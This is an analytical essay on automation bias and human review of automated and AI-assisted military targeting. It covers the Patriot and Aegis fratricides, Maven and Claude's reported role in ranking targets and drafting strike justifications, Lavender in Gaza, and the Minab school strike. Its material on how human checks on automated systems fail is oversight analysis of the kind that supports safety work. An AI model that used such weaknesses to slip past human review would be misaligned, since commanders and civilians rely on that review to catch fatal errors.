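Because accepting good advice is sensible, researchers test for automation bias by asking people for an answer, giving them advice that is sometimes wrong, and letting them change their answer. A person who switches from a right answer to a wrong one has shown automation bias. Keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice is harder to interpret, because the person may be averse to the algorithm or just confident.

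Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports such an experiment with 9,000 adults, a thousand each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

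Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The researchers scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Participants with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16% among those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

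The curve is plausible, but it measures how often people switched answers, whether the switch corrected a mistake or introduced one. The experiment also compared different people instead of teaching anyone about AI, so it does not show that a short course would make a sceptic too trusting.

Participants were also bad at the task. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five. Guessing between two answers would give 2.5, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers to anyone else's.

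### The West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. In May 2025 the researchers invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 people from the nine-country experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

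| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the paper's tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to its text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

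The two sets of switching rates don't match, but in both, cadets changed their answers much less often than the public did. The last row is the best measure of automation bias because it leaves out rounds in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. By that measure, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public.

The groups also differed in what influenced them. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. Members of the public responded about equally to every kind of adviser. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about the benefits of AI, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to believe it is more accurate than people.

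Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups differed in many other ways. More of the cadets were men, and more were studying science or engineering. The cadets also took the survey three years later, when far more people had used AI tools.

Above all, the cadets were better at the task, and people who can see that an aircraft has the wrong tail have a reason to ignore bad advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, and none of those factors had a clear effect. Skill therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

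The paper's result for algorithm aversion is much less informative. It counts aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice and 45.1% of the public's, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But the advice was right in only about half of those rounds, so for the cadets' figure to be accurate, they would have had to reject almost nine in ten pieces of good advice. The count seems to include everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, even cadets who had been right from the start. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment shows that cadets were harder to mislead, but not whether they were too reluctant to accept good advice.

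### How close is this to real work?

The task resembles one small part of air defence, matching a shape to a guide under time pressure, but it leaves out most of what makes review hard. No lives were at stake, the survey took about 12 minutes, and participants could not ask for a second sensor or telephone a neighbouring unit. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants always received advice unless the researchers had withheld it altogether.

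The AI was also wrong about half the time, so the cadets lost little by ignoring it. A system that bad would fail testing. Reviewers are more likely to use software that is right for weeks and then wrong once. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. The cadets may therefore be worse at catching a good system's mistakes than their low error rate suggests.

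Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier work with soldiers mostly measured attitudes. In 2025, for example, Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment, in which members of the US military judged hypothetical options whose features varied. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow had also studied cadets' attitudes to AI in war. According to Kahn and colleagues, such studies found that some military groups trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how people should use and oversee it. These findings help predict which systems officers would support, but an officer who approves of careful oversight may still overlook a misidentified target at the end of a night shift.

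Nobody seems to have published an experiment like the cadets' with working drone operators or targeting analysts. Kahn and colleagues list non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and members of other services as groups still to study, and these groups do much of this work.

### What the Patriot crews saw

Investigations of real accidents can fill part of this gap. The most useful ones concern the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The 2003 software followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data, but its crews had the same job as people who review AI output today.

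Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers coded radio signals from its own side, and fired when they got no reply.

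The crew checked the machine's output, but the check was not independent. The software used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as a missile, so when the crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, they were partly repeating a test the software had already applied. A fault in the Tornado's IFF, unknown to the aircraft's own crew, contributed to both the software's error and the failed check.

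The battery had little other evidence that might have helped. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fit them. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

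### A second look that fired the missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check. Units left the Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s, explains how this check failed.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

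The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush. Either way, the safeguard relied on a person remembering that a command that sounded like preparation was permission to fire. A software prompt reading "Fire on this track?" would have been a better check.

Accounts differ on how far the soldiers were at fault. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that military investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, saying there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board's view reflected hindsight bias, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Both accounts could be true, since a crew can break a written procedure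 while following habits learned in training.

### Why the Army trusted the system

The Patriot's automatic mode made sense for its main job of shooting down ballistic missiles, which leave little time for a person to work through each step. A large salvo could also overwhelm any crew. In its review of the 2003 war, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they defended. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

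But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every one of those missiles. The board estimated that up to 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually. As with the launcher classifier, a low error rate still produces many false alarms if real targets are rare enough. Of the 11 engagements Hawley counts, two hit friendly aircraft.

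The Army had also trained its crews for the wrong problem. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said in a briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had weakened. Hawley traces this partly to the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. He had warned about the risks of automatic operation in a 1992 paper.

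The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted better IFF, better links between air defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning covering every kind of IFF failure.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, reacted more drastically. It barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further accidents, but it also more or less removed the Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriot needed to stop.

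The Army's later changes were more balanced. It added oversight to its firing procedures and used cases like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question how the system had classified a track. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that crews still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

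### Aegis and a different doctrine

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships. Like the Army's Patriot, it can identify objects automatically and, in one setting, fire unless a person stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services used these systems. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. The Navy gave more of the work to people. It had several qualified sailors help identify each track, and it told them in its training material that the equipment could be wrong.

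Human reviewers can also misjudge a situation that the system has identified correctly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and expecting an attack, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

The crew of the Vincennes did not seem to recognise what the Aegis system was showing them, according to the 2024 comparison by Kahn and colleagues. The cadet study cites the incident as an example of the harm that rejecting an algorithm can do, but a crew has to notice an output before rejecting it. Stress and expectation may explain the mistake better than distrust of the machine. If so, teaching crews to trust Aegis more would not have helped much, but a display that made the aircraft's climb obvious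 might have.

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired at two of the US Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected in time, and narrowly missed the other. An investigation described in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* found weeks of unresolved faults in the ship's IFF and in Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share tactical data. According to The Washington Times (2025), operators just starting their shift did not know that the IFF had failed. The returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have shown that they were friendly.

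The crew assumed that a friendly aircraft would show up as friendly, which is closer to an error of omission than to obeying a machine that called the jets hostile. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the strike group's watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. In a summary quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy blames too little training with the rest of the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues who challenge a decision they think is wrong.

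Doctrine clearly affects how people treat a machine, but these cases do not show which service had the better approach. The systems faced different threats in different wars, and a few disasters are little evidence of how often crews correctly held their fire. Faulty IFF contributed to accidents under both doctrines. A 1991 Navy training manual told crews that IFF might be malfunctioning and that they should send aircraft to look at the contact. If they had no time for that and got no correct reply, they were to assume the contact was an enemy. Crews can therefore fire on friendly aircraft whether or not they trust their equipment.

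### How often are people wrong without AI?

A reviewer's record is hard to interpret unless we know how often people make the same mistakes unaided. As one baseline, cadets in the experiments misidentified 23% of the aircraft during practice, and young members of the public misidentified 48%, with clear pictures and no time limit. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would have been more accurate than nearly all of them, so most would have done better to follow it every time than to rely on their own judgment.

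Reports from combat describe individual errors but give few error rates. American forces lost three F-15s to friendly fire in the early weeks of the current war with Iran. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) cites a preliminary military assessment that the pilot of an F-16 ejected on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The report does not mention AI. Nobody has published how many times pilots or crews had to tell friend from enemy, so these losses cannot be turned into an error rate and compared with a machine's.

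The choice of denominator can also make the same system look excellent or alarming. In 2003, Patriots hit friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements, but also only twice in 41,000 sorties. The rate per sortie is relevant to a pilot flying home, while a crew member deciding whether to authorise a launch needs to know the share of launches that go wrong. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same cases and count both kinds of mistake.

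### Does the reviewer just take the blame?

Some critics think a human reviewer may do more for an organisation's reputation than for safety. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, compares military AI to a radiation therapy machine that kept stopping with cryptic error messages. Operators had to press a key to continue, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day, and no longer treated the messages as warnings. One operator restarted the machine several times, formally confirming each dose without knowing that the patient was receiving repeated overdoses.

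US policy required "positive human control" of automated weapons, but in Hawley's experience with air defence, developers and users thought little more than "a warm body" at the console met this requirement. If the weapon then hits the wrong aircraft, investigators can reprimand the operator and may overlook the people who chose the software's criteria or shortened the training.

The Patriot and Gettysburg cases support this objection only partly. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The Navy removed the Gettysburg's captain, but the fleet commander also wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) recounts that after the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, the pilot's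 father, a former combat pilot, told a reporter that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. Operators do not always take all the blame, though they easily can when investigators ask only who fired the weapon.

Supporters of human review can reply that these cases show what happens when reviewers lack what they need. A few more minutes would probably have saved the Tornado, and evidence that did not depend on its IFF might have too. Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and a "reject" button alone does not give them that. The Patriot crew were free to hold their fire, but their training pushed them to shoot early, and on the Gettysburg nobody challenged the captain forcefully enough.

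Time, evidence and authority help reviewers catch mistakes, but they are not always enough. The USS Gettysburg fired on friendly jets even though it had the data to recognise them and officers with the power to order a ceasefire. People also struggle to stay alert for a rare event. A general who asked for help after the Patriot accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that it is often unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

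Lauren Kahn, who worked on both aircraft experiments, is more hopeful. In Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, she argues that the main risks come more from how people use AI, and sometimes over-rely on it, than from the technology itself. The cadets' results give some reason to think that people can learn to do better. But Hawley's objection is about staying alert late in a long, quiet shift, which a 12-minute survey cannot test.

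An armed force can find out whether reviewers catch mistakes in a particular job by testing them as well as the software. It could slip known mistakes into an ordinary week's alerts, then count how many the reviewers catch and how many good alerts they reject. If they miss most of the mistakes, their approval does not make the system safer, and the force should change the job or stop counting the review as a safeguard.

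For some jobs, no change will make human review work well enough. If dozens of missiles are approaching a base, a crew that insists on checking each one may lose the base. People can still properly decide whether to switch on automatic mode, in which airspace and for how long. The commander who makes that decision hours earlier has far more control over the result than an operator with a minute to stop a launch, and should bear more of the responsibility for it.

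## What happens to human review when AI speeds up targeting?

When software proposes targets faster than people can review them, an armed force has to add reviewers, accept fewer proposals or spend less time on each one. Spending less time requires no decision, so it tends to happen by default. Israel's use of AI in Gaza and the American use of it against Iran both raise this problem, though much more is publicly known about how fast the two militaries worked than about how well they checked the targets.

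### A thousand targets at ten minutes each

If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours, which is a day's work for about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Four reviewers have only 32 hours between them, so each target gets less than two minutes, even if they take no breaks and never request another image. In general, *R* reviewers who each work *h* hours a day can spend 60*Rh*/*N* minutes on each of *N* daily proposals.

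| What the four-person unit can do | Time per target | Targets reviewed per day | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 17 reviewers | 10 minutes | 1,000 | Senior commanders, well in advance, because reviewers need training |
| Accept fewer proposals | 10 minutes | 192 | The commander, by setting a cap or a stricter threshold |
| Review less thoroughly | 1.9 minutes | 1,000 | Often nobody; reviewers hurry as the queue grows |

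If the unit accepts fewer proposals, some of the 808 targets left out may be launchers that fire that night. The unit could instead look at every target for one minute and use the remaining time to give 92 of them a further ten minutes. That is probably better than giving every target two minutes, but it depends on reviewers spotting the risky targets in the first minute. They could miss a school that the database lists as a naval building, because it would look routine.

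Ten minutes is also a low estimate for a strike near homes, where staff have to work out who lives there and which weapon would do the least harm. If each review took two hours, 1,000 targets would need 250 reviewers. But staff can do some of this work in advance. They can study a fixed target such as a barracks months before a war, then check on the day of the strike that nothing has changed.

### How the Maven Smart System works

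The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven lets a user go from raw data to a strike on one screen. The system puts drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts confirm or correct the labels. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then picks one, orders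 the strike and watches the result. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

Language models let users ask questions in ordinary English. They can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude filled this role at the start of the Iran war, before the Pentagon began moving work to other suppliers. According to Air Force Times, Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A military lawyer should be wary of starting from such a draft, because it relies on the same data as the recommendation it supports.

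*Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the wartime cell. The ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. At that rate, 20 people working without a break could spend an average of 72 seconds on each decision, though not all of the decisions would be strikes.

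The comparison measures how much work the cell could do. It does not show how many of its targets were wrong, or whether 20 people notice as many mistakes as 2,000 did.

Later estimates are higher. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* quotes an unnamed official as saying that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that draws on the same book, reports an increase from 100 targets a day to 5,000. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day at ten minutes each would take more than a hundred people working eight-hour shifts.

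Short reviews are riskier when the software is often wrong. Air Force Times puts Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and says Maven's falls below 30% in bad conditions. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since the Army's exercises, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The shortest reported reviews come from Gaza, where the Israeli military used Lavender, which reportedly lists people, and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which reportedly lists buildings. According to The Cove's summary, six unnamed intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that officers approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds, that about 10% of its outputs were wrong, and that it listed 37,000 people.

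One officer could approve all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds each, or in 771 shifts at ten minutes each. An officer might compare a name with a file in 20 seconds, but could hardly find out who else was sleeping in the house. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake.

The Israeli military called the figures "baseless in fact" and said its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". The officers are anonymous, so their account is hard to check, as is the military's denial. The Cove points out that even if the military's procedures were adequate, they were not documented well enough to withstand an independent review.

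The Cove also argues that its main point does not depend on the exact numbers. Even if the true figures were 200 seconds, 1% and 3,700 people, an army using AI recommendations on that scale would need a clear procedure for human approval. That is right, but the numbers matter a great deal for judging what happened. With those alternative figures, the list would wrongly include 37 people instead of 3,700.

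Peter Layton argues in a RUSI article, cited by The Cove, that such systems also change what officers pay attention to. Layton says AI favours what it can count, favours easier targets over harder ones, and encourages people to trust its output and act on it. If Layton is right, extra minutes will help only when officers use them to look at something other than the recommendation.

### The war with Iran

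The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before the system existed. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a statement quoted by CSET that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days.

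Averaged over the month, 13,000 targets is about 430 a day, which nine people could review at ten minutes each. The US military could certainly supply that many reviewers, or the 21 needed on the first day. If its reviews were too shallow, it more likely lacked specialists, recent imagery, or the time to use them.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He also warned that one design flaw can cause outsized problems because software combines so much of the intelligence. More broadly, he argued that leaders have confused the speed and number of strikes with military success.

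Congress heard similar concerns at a hearing in Washington on 16 September. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics warned AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets. Witnesses also said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The arithmetic supports the warning about speed. The concern about approval is broader, because it would apply even to an officer with enough time if the information on the screen were wrong.

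By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. When few real targets remain, a larger share of the software's proposals will be wrong, as with the classifier that searches for launchers. Reviewers should spend more time on each proposal, but commanders who are running out of targets may press them for new targets.

### The school in Minab

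On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including more than 120 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces had carried out the strike, two officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). According to Just Security, the inquiry's core finding was that outdated target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency caused a targeting error. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door.

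Public evidence supports the same conclusion. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base that day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. Amnesty found that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the base. The missile therefore probably hit its intended target. One person familiar with the strike said the building had been an approved target, identified as a factory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

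Unnamed sources have since described two earlier failures. In one, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the war. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not communicate with each other. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, says that the analyst had concerns as early as 2019 and that officials nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a military target (Kaine (2026)).

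The other failure came just before the strikes, when senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

Both accounts may be true, but they call for different remedies. If nobody saw the analyst's note, the military needs to connect its databases. If commanders saw a warning and went ahead, the military needs to make such warnings harder to override.

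The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports. The investigating officer reportedly submitted a first version to Central Command in April. An official told Cohen that the release was delayed for further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. President Trump has questioned whether American forces were responsible, saying "I don't think it was us" in remarks quoted in an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He later told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike.

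### What part did AI play in Minab?

No published finding establishes that AI chose the school or mislabelled it. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story carried by Oman Observer, reports that American forces used Maven in the opening strikes, that Claude does not directly create targets, and that investigators examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. Their conclusion on that question has not been published.

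The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear, but also describes the site as part of an AI-generated target list. O'Connor cites media reports that blame over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives the main opposing account. Former military leaders told Semafor that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, which staff select in advance, and that it had probably been on Central Command's list for years. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. They were describing the usual process, though, not everything that happened with this target.

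Semafor's explanation of the original error is more convincing. If an analyst was already questioning the label in 2019, the mistake predates the war's AI-assisted planning by years. But Maven may still have taken an old entry from the list, ranked it and matched it with a missile. If so, an article could fairly call the result an AI-generated list even though people had made the mistake.

AI may also have contributed indirectly by making so many strikes possible on the first day. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, notes that reports blamed the fast-moving early phase of the operation for the failure to verify the data. Without Maven, commanders might have planned 100 strikes and had more time to check each one, though they might still have chosen the same building. In any case, commanders decided how many targets to attack, and having software that could process 1,000 did not oblige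 them to strike that many on the first day.

### Why an early check can matter more than the last one

A target list records the places a military may want to attack, with their locations and what it believes they are. A no-strike list records places it must not attack, such as hospitals and schools, unless they lose their legal protection. Staff can maintain both lists in peacetime, when they have time to ask another agency or wait for a new satellite image.

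The Minab site was supposed to go through several checks. Military lawyers examine Central Command's list, and Semafor reports that people also review targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, officers are supposed to verify it with recent imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite pictures. But these checks aren't independent if everyone relies on the same outdated label. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had a similar problem, because their identification query partly repeated the software's test.

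If a school is mislabeled as a "naval facility", a lawyer can correctly advise that naval facilities are lawful targets, and a commander can correctly judge that the missile is accurate enough to spare the houses across the road. Neither judgment would save the school, because both rely on the mistaken description.

Correcting the list also protects the school in every later plan. If the record stays wrong, a reviewer has to catch the mistake each time the site comes up, perhaps with two minutes to do it. Early checks take relatively little work. Six analysts working full-time for about a month could spend an hour on each of 1,000 fixed sites. They could begin with the oldest records and compare them with public maps, since Kaine's letter says publicly available data clearly showed the building was a school.

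Software can then compare the two lists and block any target that appears on both. The check fails if nobody has entered the school on the no-strike list, or if the lists give different locations for it. It also helps little with a truck that appeared an hour ago.

Records go out of date, so each needs a deadline by which somebody must recheck it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the platform that American staff use to develop targets already warned them to re-verify old intelligence. A block that only a named officer can lift, with a written reason, is stronger than a warning that people can dismiss. It might delay an urgent strike, but a fixed building will usually still be there the next day.

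This also affects the legal argument. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A crew with a missile approaching can do very little, but planners who have had a building on their list for years can do much more, so the rush on the first day is a weak excuse. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further, arguing that the failure was so obvious that it could be evidence of the intent or recklessness needed for a war crime. That conclusion seems premature while the findings are secret, because it depends on who saw the warnings and how they understood them.

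The final check is still necessary because even a perfect target list cannot show that a family has just walked up to the gate. The final check is best suited to catching changes like this from the past hour. A reviewer with two minutes may be able to catch them if somebody has already established what the building is.

Checks after a strike can also improve the lists. The American military assesses bomb damage in three phases. Within a week of the Minab strike, it had completed the first two, which mainly show whether a weapon hit and damaged its intended target. The third draws on all available intelligence and might have revealed other outdated entries. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered it by early July. They also said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, though it could have helped commanders who were still launching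 strikes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase. That may be a sensible way to assign fault, but it doesn't help planners who need to know quickly which other records are wrong.

### Can faster analysis make strikes more careful?

The best argument for systems like Maven is that people used to spend most of their time on work that required little judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said staff once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

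Suppose an analyst has 100 minutes for a target and, at Cukor's proportions, spends 97 of them collecting data and three analyzing it. If software cuts the collecting to ten minutes, the analyst could spend the other 90 on analysis, 30 times as long as before, or keep the analysis at three minutes and finish seven targets in the same 100 minutes. The commander decides how to use the time saved. In Iran, at least some of it went into striking more targets.

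Some checks would be nearly impossible without AI. Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery. No military has enough people to re-examine every site on its lists each month. Software could compare new pictures of each site with old ones and flag a new wall or playground for an analyst. The Decoder presents the Minab failures as gaps that AI is supposed to close, which is plausible for the missed note in an unconnected database.

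CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". CSET similarly expects AI to make ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties faster and more flexible with fewer people, while maintaining quality and human judgment. CSIS supports its claim mainly with figures on speed and staffing, CSET's examples concern what software could do, and Cukor's percentages show where time could be saved, but none of this evidence measures whether fewer civilians die.

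Larry Lewis, who advised the State Department and the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies existing tasks can therefore make the same mistakes faster. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

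To find out whether Maven reduces harm, the Pentagon could compare wrong targets and civilian deaths per strike before and after its introduction, for similar targets in similar places. It would also have to count deaths per day, because if a system halves the number of civilians killed per strike but allows ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians die each day. Even the daily count would not be conclusive, since some of the extra strikes might shorten the war or stop attacks on other civilians. These comparisons would require someone to collect the data, but Hegseth dramatically scaled back the Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians, according to WYSU (2026).

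## Why do more capable AI systems put the limits under pressure?

As AI becomes more capable, armed forces give up more by keeping limits on it. When software could not reliably tell a rocket launcher from a lorry, an armed force lost little by insisting that a person decide, because the machine could not have done the job alone. Once it can, waiting for each approval may take several minutes or mean losing a target or a drone, and commanders will ask whether the check is worthwhile. Often it still is, but that depends on the weapon, the target and the enemy.

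### When jamming cuts the link

CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Nearly all of today's drones need a continuous link to an operator, which jamming, hills or distance can break. Most drones that lose the link crash or drift off course, according to CSIS. If a person must approve each strike, an enemy can prevent strikes by jamming the link. The army can either accept losing those strikes or let the drone complete them on its own.

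According to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia's V2U loitering munition can search for and select targets itself, using an AI module from the American firm Nvidia. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) draws on that intelligence and on Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered drones. The V2U carries a 2.9 kg warhead and seems to navigate under jamming by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the ground. An operator can also fly it by hand over a mobile data link. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025 and by mid-May was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day.

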